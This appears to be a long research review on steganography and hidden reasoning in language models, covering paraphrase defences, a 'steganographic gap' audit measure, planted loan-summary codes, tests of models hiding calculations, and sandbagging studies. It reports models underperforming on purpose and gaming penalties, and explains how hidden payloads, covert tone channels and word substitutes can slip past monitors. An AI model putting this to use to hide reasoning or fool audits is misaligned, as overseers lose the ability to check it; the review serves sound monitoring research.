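| Structural | Headings in capitals / in lower case | 100% | 100% | 61% | 12% | 52 |
| Structural | Numbered list / dashes | 100% | 96% | 74% | 12% | 34 |
| Syntactic | "Employment" / "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% | 24% | 28 |
| Syntactic | Active voice / passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% | 16% | 27 |
| Semantic | Neutral summary / sceptical memo | 100% | 100% | 95% | 19% | 48 |
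| Semantic | Education and job seen favourably / unfavourably | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% | 28 |

The mild paraphraser completely removed only the code that used active and passive voice. It even left the capitalised headings in place, which a person asked to remove hidden signals would probably have changed first. One reason is that the paraphraser didn't rewrite much. Depending on the code, only 27% to 54% of the two-word sequences in its output were new, compared with 68% to 84% for the aggressive version.

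The model in the third row is right 38% of the time, so reversing its decisions would give the right answer 62% of the time. The aggressive paraphraser may have partly swapped the two words between the groups instead of erasing the difference, in which case 38% is not the success it appears to be. A new model trained on the paraphrases could then learn the reversed code, which is the problem Roger's reader raised.

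The aggressive paraphraser also damaged the content more often. A model compared 100 summaries per code with their paraphrases and found damage in 16% of the aggressive paraphrases and 3% of the mild ones. The same base model had written the paraphrases, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Some of the mistakes would matter to any lender. "$11,457" became "more than $11,000", and 12 years became "a decade and a half". Another paraphrase labeled annual expenses as monthly without changing the number, which made them 12 times as high.

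To see whether such mistakes affected decisions, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code. Overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%. But accuracy on applicants the model should have accepted rose from 71% to 74%, while accuracy on those it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%. The paraphrases were vaguer and left out some details that counted against applicants, such as high expenses, so the model accepted more people.

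### Why neither result settles the matter

Neither paraphraser had much effect on the semantic codes, and a better one wouldn't help, because only an unfaithful paraphrase could remove the signal. Let *m*(*z*) be the meaning of a summary *z*, and *P*(*z*) its paraphrase. A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning, so *m*(*P*(*z*)) = *m*(*z*). A semantic code is a function *f* of the meaning, so *f*(*m*(*P*(*z*))) = *f*(*m*(*z*)), and the Receiver reads the same signal as before.

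An editor with more freedom might do better in some cases. Roger and Greenblatt tried a paraphraser that was given the original question and kept only what was relevant to it. A similar paraphraser, given the loan application, might delete complaints in the sceptical memo about information that nobody had asked for. That would be closer to fact-checking than to paraphrasing. It would also work less well on the last code in the table, because the facts about the applicant's education and job are the same for both groups, and it may be arguable whether a given degree shows ability or overqualification.

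This makes both results of the paraphrase test ambiguous. If the copy trained on paraphrases does as well as the other copy, there may have been no code, both copies may have learned a code that survived paraphrasing, or neither may have learned the code from the limited number of examples. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code, but it may also have damaged the honest reasoning or made it harder to learn from.

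The result can still be useful evidence, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of using a code in its wording, a 5% chance of using one in its meaning, and a 90% chance of using none. Suppose also that the test finds no difference 20% of the time when the code is in the wording, and 90% of the time when the code is in the meaning or there is no code. If the test then finds no difference, the probability of a code in the wording falls from 5% to about 1%, while the probability of one in the meaning stays at about 5%. If the test does find a difference, the probability of either kind of code rises only to one in three, because models without a code are much more common and paraphrasing sometimes damages their reasoning, which also produces a difference.

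On this reading, Anthropic's results are decent evidence against a code in the wording of maths traces, but they provide little evidence about codes in the meaning. The loan experiment doesn't overturn these results, because Anwar and colleagues tested the paraphrasing step and did not train new models on the paraphrases. They also used a different model as the paraphraser, and Anthropic's paraphraser had a newer prompt designed to reduce copying.

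The paper lists three further caveats. The researchers planted their codes through direct training, and a code that emerged during reinforcement learning might be noisier and easier to remove, so the experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not that it always will. Loan summaries also leave a lot of room for slanting the content. A maths trace leaves less, although the choice of which approach to try first could still carry a signal. Each summary also contained one known code with one purpose, whereas a real model might combine several.

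### The gap on the same summaries

A reader's usable information is what a message is worth to that reader, meaning the best expected utility the reader can reach with the message minus the best without it. The Auditor measures it on an auditing task, which is a question with known answers and a scoring rule. The steganographic gap is the Receiver's usable information minus the Sentinel's. Here the auditing task is the loan decision, and the Receiver is the model that learned the code. For the Sentinel, Anwar and colleagues trained the same base model to make loan decisions from 1,500 ordinary summaries, none of which contained a code. It was right 68.2% of the time on ordinary summaries, close to the ceiling of about 70%. Both models decide from the summary alone and would be equally accurate without it, so their baselines cancel out and the gap is the difference in their accuracy.

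A Receiver that is always right should therefore score about 30 points higher than a Sentinel that can use only the finances. The gap was between 27 and 34 points for four of the codes, and it was as large for the semantic code that no paraphraser could disrupt as for the syntactic ones. The Auditor doesn't need to know where the signal is or how to remove it.

The other two gaps, of 52 and 48 points, were too large because the Sentinel's accuracy had fallen to about 50%, no better than guessing. The summaries with capitalised headings were long and full of hedges, whereas the Sentinel had learned from short bulleted lists, and the unfamiliar style led it to accept nearly everyone. When the researchers had it rewrite each of these summaries in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, which reduces the gap to about 35 points.

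This is reassuring about the capitalised headings but less so about the method. About 17 points of the original gap came from the Sentinel's trouble with the style, not from hidden information. A model that hid nothing but wrote unusually might produce a positive gap for the same reason, and an Auditor who didn't know about the code would have had no expected value of 30 points to check the result against. So a positive gap has some of the same ambiguity as a positive paraphrase test. The gap still has an advantage, because an Auditor can improve the Sentinel and see whether the gap shrinks, without having to certify that a paraphrase is both faithful and free of codes.

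Rewriting the sceptical memo left the gap at about 50 points. Anwar and colleagues argue that this figure is real because the memo contains both a hidden signal and misleading remarks that only the Receiver ignores, so it helps the Receiver and harms the Sentinel. They noticed this only after the fact, and their interpretation is debatable because usable information, by definition, depends on the best decision rule available to the Sentinel. A rule as simple as "ignore complaints about missing documents" might bring the Sentinel back to nearly 70%. The Auditor could train the Sentinel on such memos until it learned that rule. But if the training included the biased decisions as correct answers, the Sentinel would soon learn the code too and become a second Receiver.

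Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to check the paraphrasers. For the favourable and unfavourable readings of an applicant's background, it went from 28 points to 29 after the mild paraphrase and 30 after the aggressive one, so the code was intact. For "employment" and "job" it fell to 12 and then to −32. The Sentinel's accuracy hardly changed, by at most 2.7 points across all the codes, so the drop came from the Receiver. It had probably learned to rely on the code and to ignore the finances, and without the code it did much worse than a model that had only ever used the finances. A gap of zero or below therefore shows that this Receiver has lost its advantage over the Sentinel, but not that the paraphrase has erased every trace of the signal.

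Using the gap to detect hidden information is easier here than it would be in practice, because the experimenters knew which model could read the code and scored it on the decision the code was meant to influence. An Auditor who scored only whether the models could state the applicant's income might have found no gap.

### A code that anyone can read

Anwar and colleagues got a very different result in another version of the loan experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. This time the biased data always favoured the Welsh. The model reached about 90% accuracy on the loan decisions, well above the 70% possible from the finances alone, so the tone clearly carried information.

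But there was no positive gap. The Sentinel, which was the same model without the extra training, also made the right decision 88% of the time when it had the summary. The summary improved its accuracy by about 22 points, compared with 11 for the Receiver, because the Sentinel had been worse at the task without one. Almost any reader would infer a rejection from a gloomy summary, so the Receiver's training gave it no advantage.

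The researchers also asked both models to name the applicant's nationality from the summary. Neither could, with accuracies of 44% and 46%. The summaries still contained information about nationality, because nationality determines the decision in these data. A reader who knew this could answer "Welsh" whenever the summary pointed to acceptance and be right about 88% of the time. The trained model had learned to write differently about the two groups but could not infer the group from its own text. A gap of zero can therefore mean that both models read the signal equally well, as with the decision, or that neither can use it, as with nationality.

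Anwar and colleagues don't count the tone code as steganography, because any capable model can read it. This fits the ordinary idea of a hidden message fairly well, since a letter hides nothing if the warden can understand it as easily as the accomplice can. But nationality influenced the decision even though the developers had penalised any mention of it. A monitor that searched the summaries for the words "English" and "Welsh" would have found nothing wrong, and the code being readable would not have helped the rejected applicants. It seems most accurate to call the tone a covert channel but not a steganographic one, since it carried information that the overseers had tried to keep out. An Auditor could look for it without using the gap, by changing the nationality on an application and checking whether the tone of the summary changes.

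The line between the two is not very sharp, though. Summaries using the last code in the table also described one group favourably and the other unfavourably, in the same direction as the decision. A Sentinel that followed the tone should have done very well on them, but the actual Sentinel scored only 72%, which left a gap of 28 points. This is probably because it had learned from ordinary summaries to decide based on the finances, whereas the Sentinel in the tone experiment had no such training and was told to rely on the summary. The two experiments also used different models and summaries, so this isn't a clean comparison. But it suggests that whether a code counts as steganography can depend on how the Auditor prepared the Sentinel, and that an Auditor should try more than one Sentinel.

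An open code may also become private as training continues. Anwar and colleagues report that when Farquhar and colleagues trained a model in the original version of this task, it first learned an open code based on sentiment. After much more reinforcement learning, it switched to a private code that the trained model could read better than the base model. Anwar and colleagues saw only the first stage in their own experiment, and they attribute the different result to differences in the model's ability and the stability of training. A developer who finds an open code during training therefore has reason to keep measuring the gap, even if it starts at zero.

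## Thirty-nine models asked to hide their reasoning

In the loan experiments, the models used codes because researchers had trained them to. *NEST* (2026) tested 39 language models on five datasets to see whether they could hide their reasoning when simply told to. None of the models did significantly better by hiding its reasoning in other text than by writing meaningless filler.

### Computing and embedding

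*NEST* separates the two skills a model needs to hide its reasoning. The model has to compute a hidden result, such as the answer to a maths problem, and embed that work in text on another subject, such as gardening. A model could have either skill without the other. It might solve the problem but let some arithmetic slip into the gardening advice, or write ordinary gardening advice that doesn't help it solve the problem.

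Hiding a calculation is also harder than hiding a finished message. Each step depends on the one before, so the model has to recover every hidden result from its own text before it can continue. If it has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step and can't repair its mistakes, it will complete a 20-step calculation about 36% of the time. The perfectly secure schemes that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested avoided this problem because a separate program hid a message that already existed.

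### Why filler is the right comparison

*NEST* compares hidden reasoning with three baselines. With plain reasoning, the model reasons openly, which shows how well it can do when it doesn't have to hide its reasoning. With a direct answer, it writes nothing before answering. With filler, the answer comes after meaningless text, which gives the model more room to compute but contains nothing about the problem.

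*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that placing filler (the numbers from 1 to 100) before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 11 percentage points on multi-step arithmetic and 10 points on four-digit multiplication. A study that compared hidden reasoning only with direct answers could mistake a gain of this size for evidence of a code.

The gain from hidden reasoning therefore has two parts:

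hidden − direct = (filler − direct) + (hidden − filler)

Suppose a model gets 20% of problems right when it answers directly, 30% with filler, 30% when it hides its reasoning in gardening advice, and 90% when it reasons openly. Filler and advice both add 10 points over answering directly, so the content of the advice doesn't account for the gain. Even if the advice gets past the monitor every time, it contains no usable information to hide. The steganographic gap can't be positive either, because the Receiver's usable information is zero and a Sentinel that is free to ignore the text can't have less than zero.

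In a training experiment from the same filler study, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B two questions at once and tried to get it to reason about the second in its trace for the first. It answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. Deleting the first trace lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing the trace with a single random token restored accuracy completely. The drop of about two points could easily be mistaken for evidence of hidden information, when it came from leaving that position empty.

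The type of filler also affects accuracy. Lists of animals or fruits cut another model's accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to nearly zero, mostly because the model stopped answering in the required format. Hidden reasoning would look impressive next to such a poor baseline. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that the benefit of filler grows with its length, then levels off and eventually declines. A fair comparison needs filler that suits the model and is about as long as the text it replaces.

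The comparison can also be too strict. Writing sensible gardening advice may distract a model in a way that filler doesn't, and a small amount of hidden information might only offset the distraction. Total accuracy would then be no higher than with filler, even though the text contained useful information. One way to check is to swap in advice the model wrote for a different problem, as in Liu and colleagues' test. If accuracy falls, the original text probably mattered. Hiding its reasoning would still give such a model no practical benefit, since it would do just as well with filler.

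### What "no significant gain" rules out

*NEST* used a paired test, which compares a model's results on the same questions under two conditions. This removes noise from differences in question difficulty between the conditions. Only questions on which the results differ help to decide which condition is better.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions once with hidden reasoning and once with filler. It gets 16 right only with hidden reasoning and 10 right only with filler, a net gain of 3 percentage points. If the two conditions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 33% of the time, so the gain isn't statistically significant. With 26 such questions, the split would have to be at least 19 to 7, a gain of 6 percentage points, to be significant at the usual 5% level.

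With 39 models tested at that threshold, about one would show a significant gain by luck alone. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by 39, which would require a split of at least 22 to 4 in the example, a gain of 9 points. A result of "no significant gain" is therefore much better evidence against large gains than against small ones. Large gains matter most for monitoring. A model can't do much with a 2-point gain from hidden reasoning, but it could do difficult work unobserved if it recovered most of the benefit of open reasoning.

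### Counting and other simple tasks

*NEST* reports a simple counting task separately from the five datasets. The result was different on this task, where Claude Opus 4.5 got most of the hidden counts right. A count is much easier to hide than a calculation because the model only has to keep one small number up to date, and four bits are enough for any count from 0 to 15. The result suggests that some models have the basic ability to do hidden work, but that it breaks down when the work becomes more complicated.

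Zolkowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025). Under ordinary conditions, the models they tested couldn't pass even short messages without a monitor noticing, though they sometimes succeeded with extra help. They also showed some ability to encode their reasoning on a simple task that required tracking a changing state, but they could rarely disguise it well enough to fool a monitor.

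Newer work suggests that some of these failures occur because the decoding model misses a message that is there. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, gave three small commercial models a short message and a rule for hiding it, and collected 7,200 texts. A program then checked the texts for the message and found it in 168 where the decoding model had missed it. Another 706 texts contained the message in forms that the instructions hadn't specified, which the researchers discovered only by examining the texts. They may have missed other forms, so a failed check doesn't prove that a text hides nothing.

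Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 675 of those 706 texts. When all three models tried to decode the same 158 texts with the same rule, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Gemini 3.5 Flash had written nearly all of these 158 texts, which may have helped it.

Measuring the steganographic gap reliably requires a Sentinel that is about as good as the Receiver at this kind of decoding, which general ability may not guarantee. If an Auditor used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the Sentinel for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gap on these texts would be almost 99 points, even though both models knew the rule.

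Successful decoding can also be misleading. Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts that Gemini 3.5 Flash had decoded correctly. The model returned the old message 44 times and the new one four times. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. The model probably reads the hidden text but corrects what looks like a spelling mistake. That would do little harm to a message in English, but one wrong digit can ruin a hidden calculation.

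### Newer models

The finding seems to hold for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at least for difficult maths. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning within ordinary, unrelated text. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, describes the main test from the model's system card. OpenAI asked Astra to solve a maths problem while doing another task, without alerting a monitor. Astra could solve such problems, but a monitor that read everything and looked for irrelevant maths always detected it.

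This setting favoured the monitor, which had information about what sort of hidden work to look for. According to the commentary, people and models also struggle to do maths beyond a certain difficulty without writing it down, so other kinds of reasoning might be easier to hide. The test measures detection rather than the value of hidden text compared with filler, so it isn't a direct replication of *NEST*.

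Astra is much better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its reasoning traces. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about the trace 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. A model without any such control would have little chance of embedding a message in its trace, though this control isn't itself steganography.

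Google DeepMind has similarly reported that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, though its traces remain "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation" (quoted in Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). "Spontaneous" limits this statement to what Argon does unasked, whereas *NEST* asked models to hide their reasoning.

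The bigger change is in what models can do without writing anything. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, conclude that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. When the institute assessed Astra for its release, it put the figure at around 30 minutes and warned that this might be too high, because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

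A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning doesn't need to hide that reasoning in text. In the made-up example above, suppose a newer model gets 80% of the problems right with filler or with a direct answer. Its hidden text could still add nothing to its accuracy, and *NEST*'s test would give the same result as before, but a monitor reading the text would now miss most of the reasoning. So the finding that models are bad at steganography is reassuring only about tasks they can't do without writing, and there are fewer of these than a year ago.

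OpenAI similarly suggests that the risk of Astra evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can also write notes that help it without revealing its plan. A revolutionary who knows the secret police will read his notebook can still write down the train times. Such notes would have no steganographic gap, because any reader can understand them, but they would let the model do more than it could with unwritten reasoning alone. The objection seems right, although it applies only where the incriminating part of the plan is simple enough to leave unwritten.

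### What training could add

A model that hides its reasoning when asked clearly has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have misunderstood, refused or deliberately done badly. Even a model that tries its best has to invent a code on the spot and recognise it later. Training can remove this difficulty by rewarding the model whenever its writing and reading happen to match, so that it never has to settle on a code explicitly. Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 to use a simple code in 2023, when models were very bad at hiding information unaided.

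In that experiment the researchers chose the code. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, showed that a model can come up with its own substitutes. They didn't ask the models to hide anything, but used reinforcement learning to reward small models for correct answers and penalise them for using certain words in their traces.

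The models replaced the penalised words and carried on reasoning much as before. In a multiplication task, the researchers extended the list of forbidden expressions twice, to about 70, and the model got around it each time. In another task, the model had to keep track of a coin through a series of flips. Its accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to chance, when the researchers inserted one fixed substitute at the start of every trace. Inserting the same opening without the substitute had no effect. The model was therefore relying on the substitutes to get its answers.

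A third model, trained on questions about the characters in short stories, also began to use substitutes for names that had never appeared in its training. A developer who penalises a few expressions could therefore become unable to spot many others.

These experiments differ greatly from the hidden calculations in *NEST*. The models stayed on the same subject and changed only some of the words, and the monitor was only a list of forbidden strings. Many of the substitutes had similar meanings to the originals, so a Sentinel would probably have understood them, leaving little or no gap. The coin task used more arbitrary substitutes, but only one of three training runs succeeded.

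Training a model directly to hide its reasoning can also fail. In the experiment with two questions, Qwen3-235B never learned to put reasoning about one question into its trace for the other, because it always found an easier way to earn the reward. For example, when the reward favoured a short second trace relative to the first, the model made the first one longer. With a single question and a different reward, however, it learned to write traces that the trained model could use but that misled the original model. Whether training produces a code seems to depend heavily on whether there is an easier way to earn the reward.

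The effect of ordinary training is also unclear. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their traces, and that further training after the initial stage made them worse at it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. So a developer can't assume that a model that fails *NEST*'s test early in training will still fail it at the end.

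A more informative test would train a copy of the model to hide its reasoning and measure how much training that takes. If the copy learned to do so after a few hundred examples, the original model's failure when prompted would offer little reassurance that it lacks the ability. If the copy still failed after extensive training with no easier way to earn the reward, that would be much stronger evidence of a real limit, though only for training on a similar scale. Shiromani, in *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, proposes a related approach, which looks for the ability in how learning carries over from one task to another.

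## A payload that matters only later: what the gap misses

In the loan experiments, Anwar and colleagues knew which decision the codes influenced, so they knew what to test. An Auditor who suspects a hidden message but doesn't know its purpose has to guess which task to use, and the steganographic gap on that task can be zero even though the message hides something. Anwar and colleagues prove two theorems about how this can happen and concede several practical limits.

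### Payloads irrelevant to the task

The provider of a language model may put a watermark in the model's text, a pattern in the choice of tokens that identifies the provider to anyone with the key. Suppose the Auditor asks the Receiver and the Sentinel to solve a maths problem that the text discusses. Knowing who provided the model doesn't help solve the problem, so the gap is zero even if the Receiver reads the watermark perfectly. A classical test that compares the text with unwatermarked text might still detect the pattern.

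Anwar and colleagues see this mostly as a strength. The gap measures how much the hidden information improves decisions, not its amount, so a single bit can produce a large gap if it settles an important decision. A long payload that nobody can use produces no gap. Classical tests generally detect long payloads more easily than short ones.

But whether a payload is irrelevant depends on the task. If the Auditor asks whose model wrote the text, and four providers are equally likely, a Receiver with the key is always right, while a Sentinel that can only guess is right a quarter of the time. The same watermark then produces a gap of 75 percentage points.

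### A missing fact

A payload can also concern the right question and still be useless during the test. Suppose the east gate is unguarded on half of all nights, and a lamp in the tower is lit on half of all nights, independently of the gate. One prisoner has seen Friday's duty roster, so he knows in advance whether the gate will be unguarded that night and whether the lamp will be lit. The accomplice can see the lamp from his cell, but only on the night itself. The letter hides a single bit, which encodes whether the answers to those two questions are the same.

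Let *Y* be 1 if the gate will be unguarded and *W* be 1 if the lamp will be on. The payload is *S* = *Y* ⊕ *W* (exclusive-or), which is 0 if *Y* and *W* are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Gate unguarded (*Y*) | Lamp on (*W*) | Payload (*S* = *Y* ⊕ *W*) | Receiver's best guess from *S* alone | Receiver's answer from *S* and *W* (*S* ⊕ *W*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Right half the time | 0 |
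| 0 | 1 | 1 | Right half the time | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Right half the time | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Right half the time | 1 |

On Wednesday the warden questions the accomplice in a windowless room, where he can't see the lamp. The gate is equally likely to be guarded or unguarded whatever the payload's value, so the letter doesn't help him and the gap is zero. On Friday he sees the lamp, combines it with the payload, and knows for certain whether the gate is guarded.

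Anwar and colleagues' state-omission theorem generalises this. The auditing context is everything the two models see during the test apart from the message. For any such context, there is a message, a task and a missing fact *W* for which the gap is zero without *W* and positive with it. The message in their proof has a visible part, which anyone can read, and an encrypted payload. The proof makes two main assumptions:

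- **Perfect secrecy.** Without the key, the encrypted payload reveals nothing about its content. For a single bit, the Sender and Receiver can achieve this by sharing a secret coin toss and flipping the bit if it came up heads. The proof needs this once *W* is part of the test, because a Sentinel that could read the payload would then do as well as the Receiver. The zero gap without *W* doesn't depend on secrecy, since the payload is then useless even to someone who can read it.
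- **Equal ability.** The Receiver and the Sentinel are equally good at the task apart from the key. Without *W*, both can use only the visible part of the message, and equal ability ensures that they gain the same amount from it. With a weaker Sentinel, the gap could be positive even if the message hid nothing. When *W* is included, the proof uses equal ability again to cancel out the two models' accuracy without the message.

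Let β be the accuracy that both models reach without the message, and γ the Sentinel's accuracy with it. With *W* in the test, the Receiver is always right, so:

gap = (1 − β) − (γ − β) = 1 − γ

Suppose the letter also contains an open remark that lets any reader predict the gate correctly 80% of the time. Without the lamp, both readers improve from 50% to 80%, and the gap is zero. With the lamp, the accomplice reaches 100% and the Sentinel stays at 80%, so the gap is 20 points.

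The gap is exactly zero in this example because the lamp is as unpredictable as a fair coin. If it were on 80% of the time, the accomplice could assume it would be on and be right about the gate 80% of the time, even in the windowless room. If the letter contained no open remark, the gap would then already be 30 points on Wednesday. A missing fact with the same value in every test would hide nothing from a Receiver that knew that value.

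This complicates one of Anwar and colleagues' examples of a missing fact, a model's awareness of whether it is being evaluated. During a test, the model is always being evaluated, so a Receiver that recognises this and tries its best could decode the payload just as if the Auditor had supplied the fact. The greater concern is that awareness of evaluation could lead a Receiver not to try its best.

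Anwar and colleagues also mention that an Auditor may be unable to reproduce the surroundings of agents that use tools or browse the web. This seems a more serious problem. The Sender has to know *W*, or at least whether it matches the answer, when it writes the message. If an agent has a file open while it writes its reasoning trace, and the Auditor later replays the trace without the file, the Auditor could measure a gap of zero for a trace that helped the agent a great deal. Monitors that only watch messages face a related limit. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that fixing a message's usefulness for every declared task can leave a full private bit undetermined.

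Running the same test more often doesn't help if *W* never appears in it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies a milder problem, in which the decisive condition is rare in tests but common in real use. Suppose a condition occurs in 1 test in 10,000 but in half of all real uses, and two models behave identically except that one always fails under it. An evaluator who runs 1,000 random tests has only about a 10% chance of encountering the condition. Srivastava's bound implies that no method of estimating the failure rate in real use from those tests can guarantee an average error below about 11 percentage points. The evaluator would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of encountering the condition at least once.

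### Longer lists of tasks

An Auditor can also use many different tasks, but Anwar and colleagues' finite-family theorem shows that no finite list of tasks catches every hidden payload. For any list, the Sender can toss a coin unrelated to the answers, encrypt the result and put it in the message. The gap is zero on every listed task, because the coin toss helps with none of them. On a new task, guessing how the coin landed, the Receiver is always right and the Sentinel is right half the time, so the gap is 50 points. If the Auditor adds this task to the list, the Sender can hide the result of another coin toss instead.

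A coin toss can be harmful if two accomplices secretly share the result. They can use it to choose between two nights for their escape, and the warden can't predict their choice from anything he knows about the prison.

Anwar and colleagues also prove two more encouraging results. If the gap is zero on every listed task, the payload is useless to the Receiver for all of them. This is because, under the two assumptions above, the Sentinel gets exactly as much from the message as the Receiver would from its visible part, so the gap equals whatever the payload adds for the Receiver. This gives a guarantee to an Auditor who knows which decisions would be harmful and can test them under realistic conditions. It doesn't apply to a code that the Sentinel can read, such as the gloomy or cheerful tone of the loan summaries.

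The other result is that adding tasks to the list never enlarges the set of payloads that escape it. A payload that escapes the longer list has a gap of zero on every task, including those on the shorter list, so it also escapes the shorter list. This doesn't establish how much the set shrinks, or whether it shrinks at all.

The set of payloads that the gap misses can remain very large. Suppose an Auditor cares about 20 independent yes-or-no facts, each with even odds, and asks about them one at a time. A payload that states one of the facts will produce a gap. But the Sender could choose a group of facts and hide whether an odd or even number of them are true. If the group contains at least two facts, this payload doesn't help the Auditor answer a question about any single fact, so it produces no gap. There are 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 possible groups, and the 20 tasks rule out only the 20 groups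 that contain a single fact. The Auditor could add tasks that ask whether an odd or even number of facts in a particular group are true, but each would rule out only one more payload.

Giving the models more information works much better here. If each of the 20 tasks reveals 19 of the facts and asks for the remaining one, a Receiver can work out the answer whenever the payload's group includes that fact. Every group includes at least one fact, so these 20 tasks detect all 1,048,575 payloads. This supports Anwar and colleagues' advice to make the auditing context as close to real use as possible. But extra information, unlike an extra task, can also eliminate the gap, because if it reveals the answer, both models are right without the message.

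An escaping payload can be related to the context in which the Sender wrote the message. Anwar and colleagues write that it has to be unrelated, which is true of the coin toss in their proof but not in general. For example, if English and Welsh applicants have similar incomes, a loan summary that secretly encodes nationality escapes any task about income, even though the applicant's nationality is on the form that the Sender read.

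These results are also about the true gap, which an Auditor can only estimate. As with the 39 models asked to hide their reasoning, running more tests produces more results that look significant by chance, and correcting for this with a stricter threshold makes small gaps harder to detect.

### Poorly chosen tasks and delayed effects

Anwar and colleagues showed how much the gap depends on the choice of task. In an experiment with reasoning traces, they inserted remarks into some of them to indicate awareness of being in an evaluation, then applied Rot13 to the traces they gave the Sentinel. This cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet and leaves digits unchanged. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to answer the original question, the one that the trace worked through, because the Sentinel could get most of what it needed from the numbers. But when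 the Sentinel had to detect the inserted remarks, the gap rose sharply as they enciphered more of the words. An Auditor who used only the original question would have concluded that the cipher hid almost nothing.

They acknowledge that choosing the wrong task is a key shortcoming but consider it manageable. They mainly suggest using a set of tasks based on specific threats, much as security testers try a range of known attacks. This seems reasonable when the Auditor can list the threats, and the two encouraging results above support it, but it helps less against a purpose nobody has thought of.

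For this problem, Anwar and colleagues suggest methods that don't need a chosen task, such as hiding part of a trace and asking the Receiver and the Sentinel to fill it in. A Receiver that knew the code might do better, but only if the rest of the trace contained clues to the missing part, so a single hidden bit that appeared only once could still escape detection. They leave developing such methods to future work.

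The paper describes delayed effects as the framework's main security weakness. A Receiver may decode a message now and act on it only after the test has ended. For example, if a letter that arrives on Monday sets an escape for Friday, a warden who stops watching the accomplice on Wednesday will see nothing unusual.

Asking about the information may work when watching for its effects doesn't. Suppose the warden asks on Monday which of the next seven nights the prisoners have chosen. An accomplice who answers as well as he can is always right, while a Sentinel who guesses is right about 14% of the time, so the gap is 86 points four days before the escape. This works only if the warden thinks of the question and the accomplice cooperates. It also fails if the accomplice can't understand the letter until he learns something else on Friday, such as whether the lamp is on.

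Anwar and colleagues argue that delay isn't a problem in their main setting, where a model writes a trace and then answers immediately. This is true for a single question, but some agents save notes for later sessions, and a payload in those notes might not affect anything for weeks.

### Models that do worse than they could

An Auditor can observe only what the models do with a message when prompted, not the best they could do. If the Sentinel makes poor use of the message, as it did with the capitalised loan summaries, the measured gap is too large and the Auditor may infer hidden information where there is none. If the Receiver makes poor use of the message, the measured gap is too small and the Auditor may miss a payload.

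The errors reverse when a model does worse than it could without the message. Usable information is the improvement over that baseline, so a Receiver whose baseline is too low seems to gain more from the message than it does. Anwar and colleagues suggest reducing such errors by fine-tuning the models or taking the best of several attempts.

A Receiver that knows how the test works might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anwar and colleagues accept that this could defeat their method but argue that sandbagging is harder here than in an ordinary test. A Receiver that ignored the trace would look suspicious, so it would have to lower its performance to about the Sentinel's level. The Auditor could make that level hard to match by keeping the Sentinel's identity secret or using several Sentinels.

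There is some evidence that aiming for a particular score is hard. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, told models to answer multiple-choice questions at a given percentage of their ability. Claude Opus 5 still got 98% of the questions right when asked for 80% or 60%, but got 22% when asked for 40% and 1% when asked for 20%. Random guessing would get about a quarter right, so a score of 1% shows that the model used its knowledge of the right answers to avoid them.

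Training brought the scores much closer to their targets. Gan and colleagues trained a small model on a weaker model's answers and then adjusted how strongly the training affected it. Its scores came within 1.9 percentage points, on average, of targets set at 80% and 60% of its original score. But when they used one such setting on two other benchmarks without recalibrating, the scores missed the target by an average of 14.2 points. A Receiver facing an unknown Sentinel would have no scores to calibrate against, which supports Anwar and colleagues' argument.

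Convincing imitation is nevertheless possible. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours, the second team had caught one of them, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three honest models. Sandbagging was harder to detect when the first team had trained the models to imitate the outputs of a real, weaker model.

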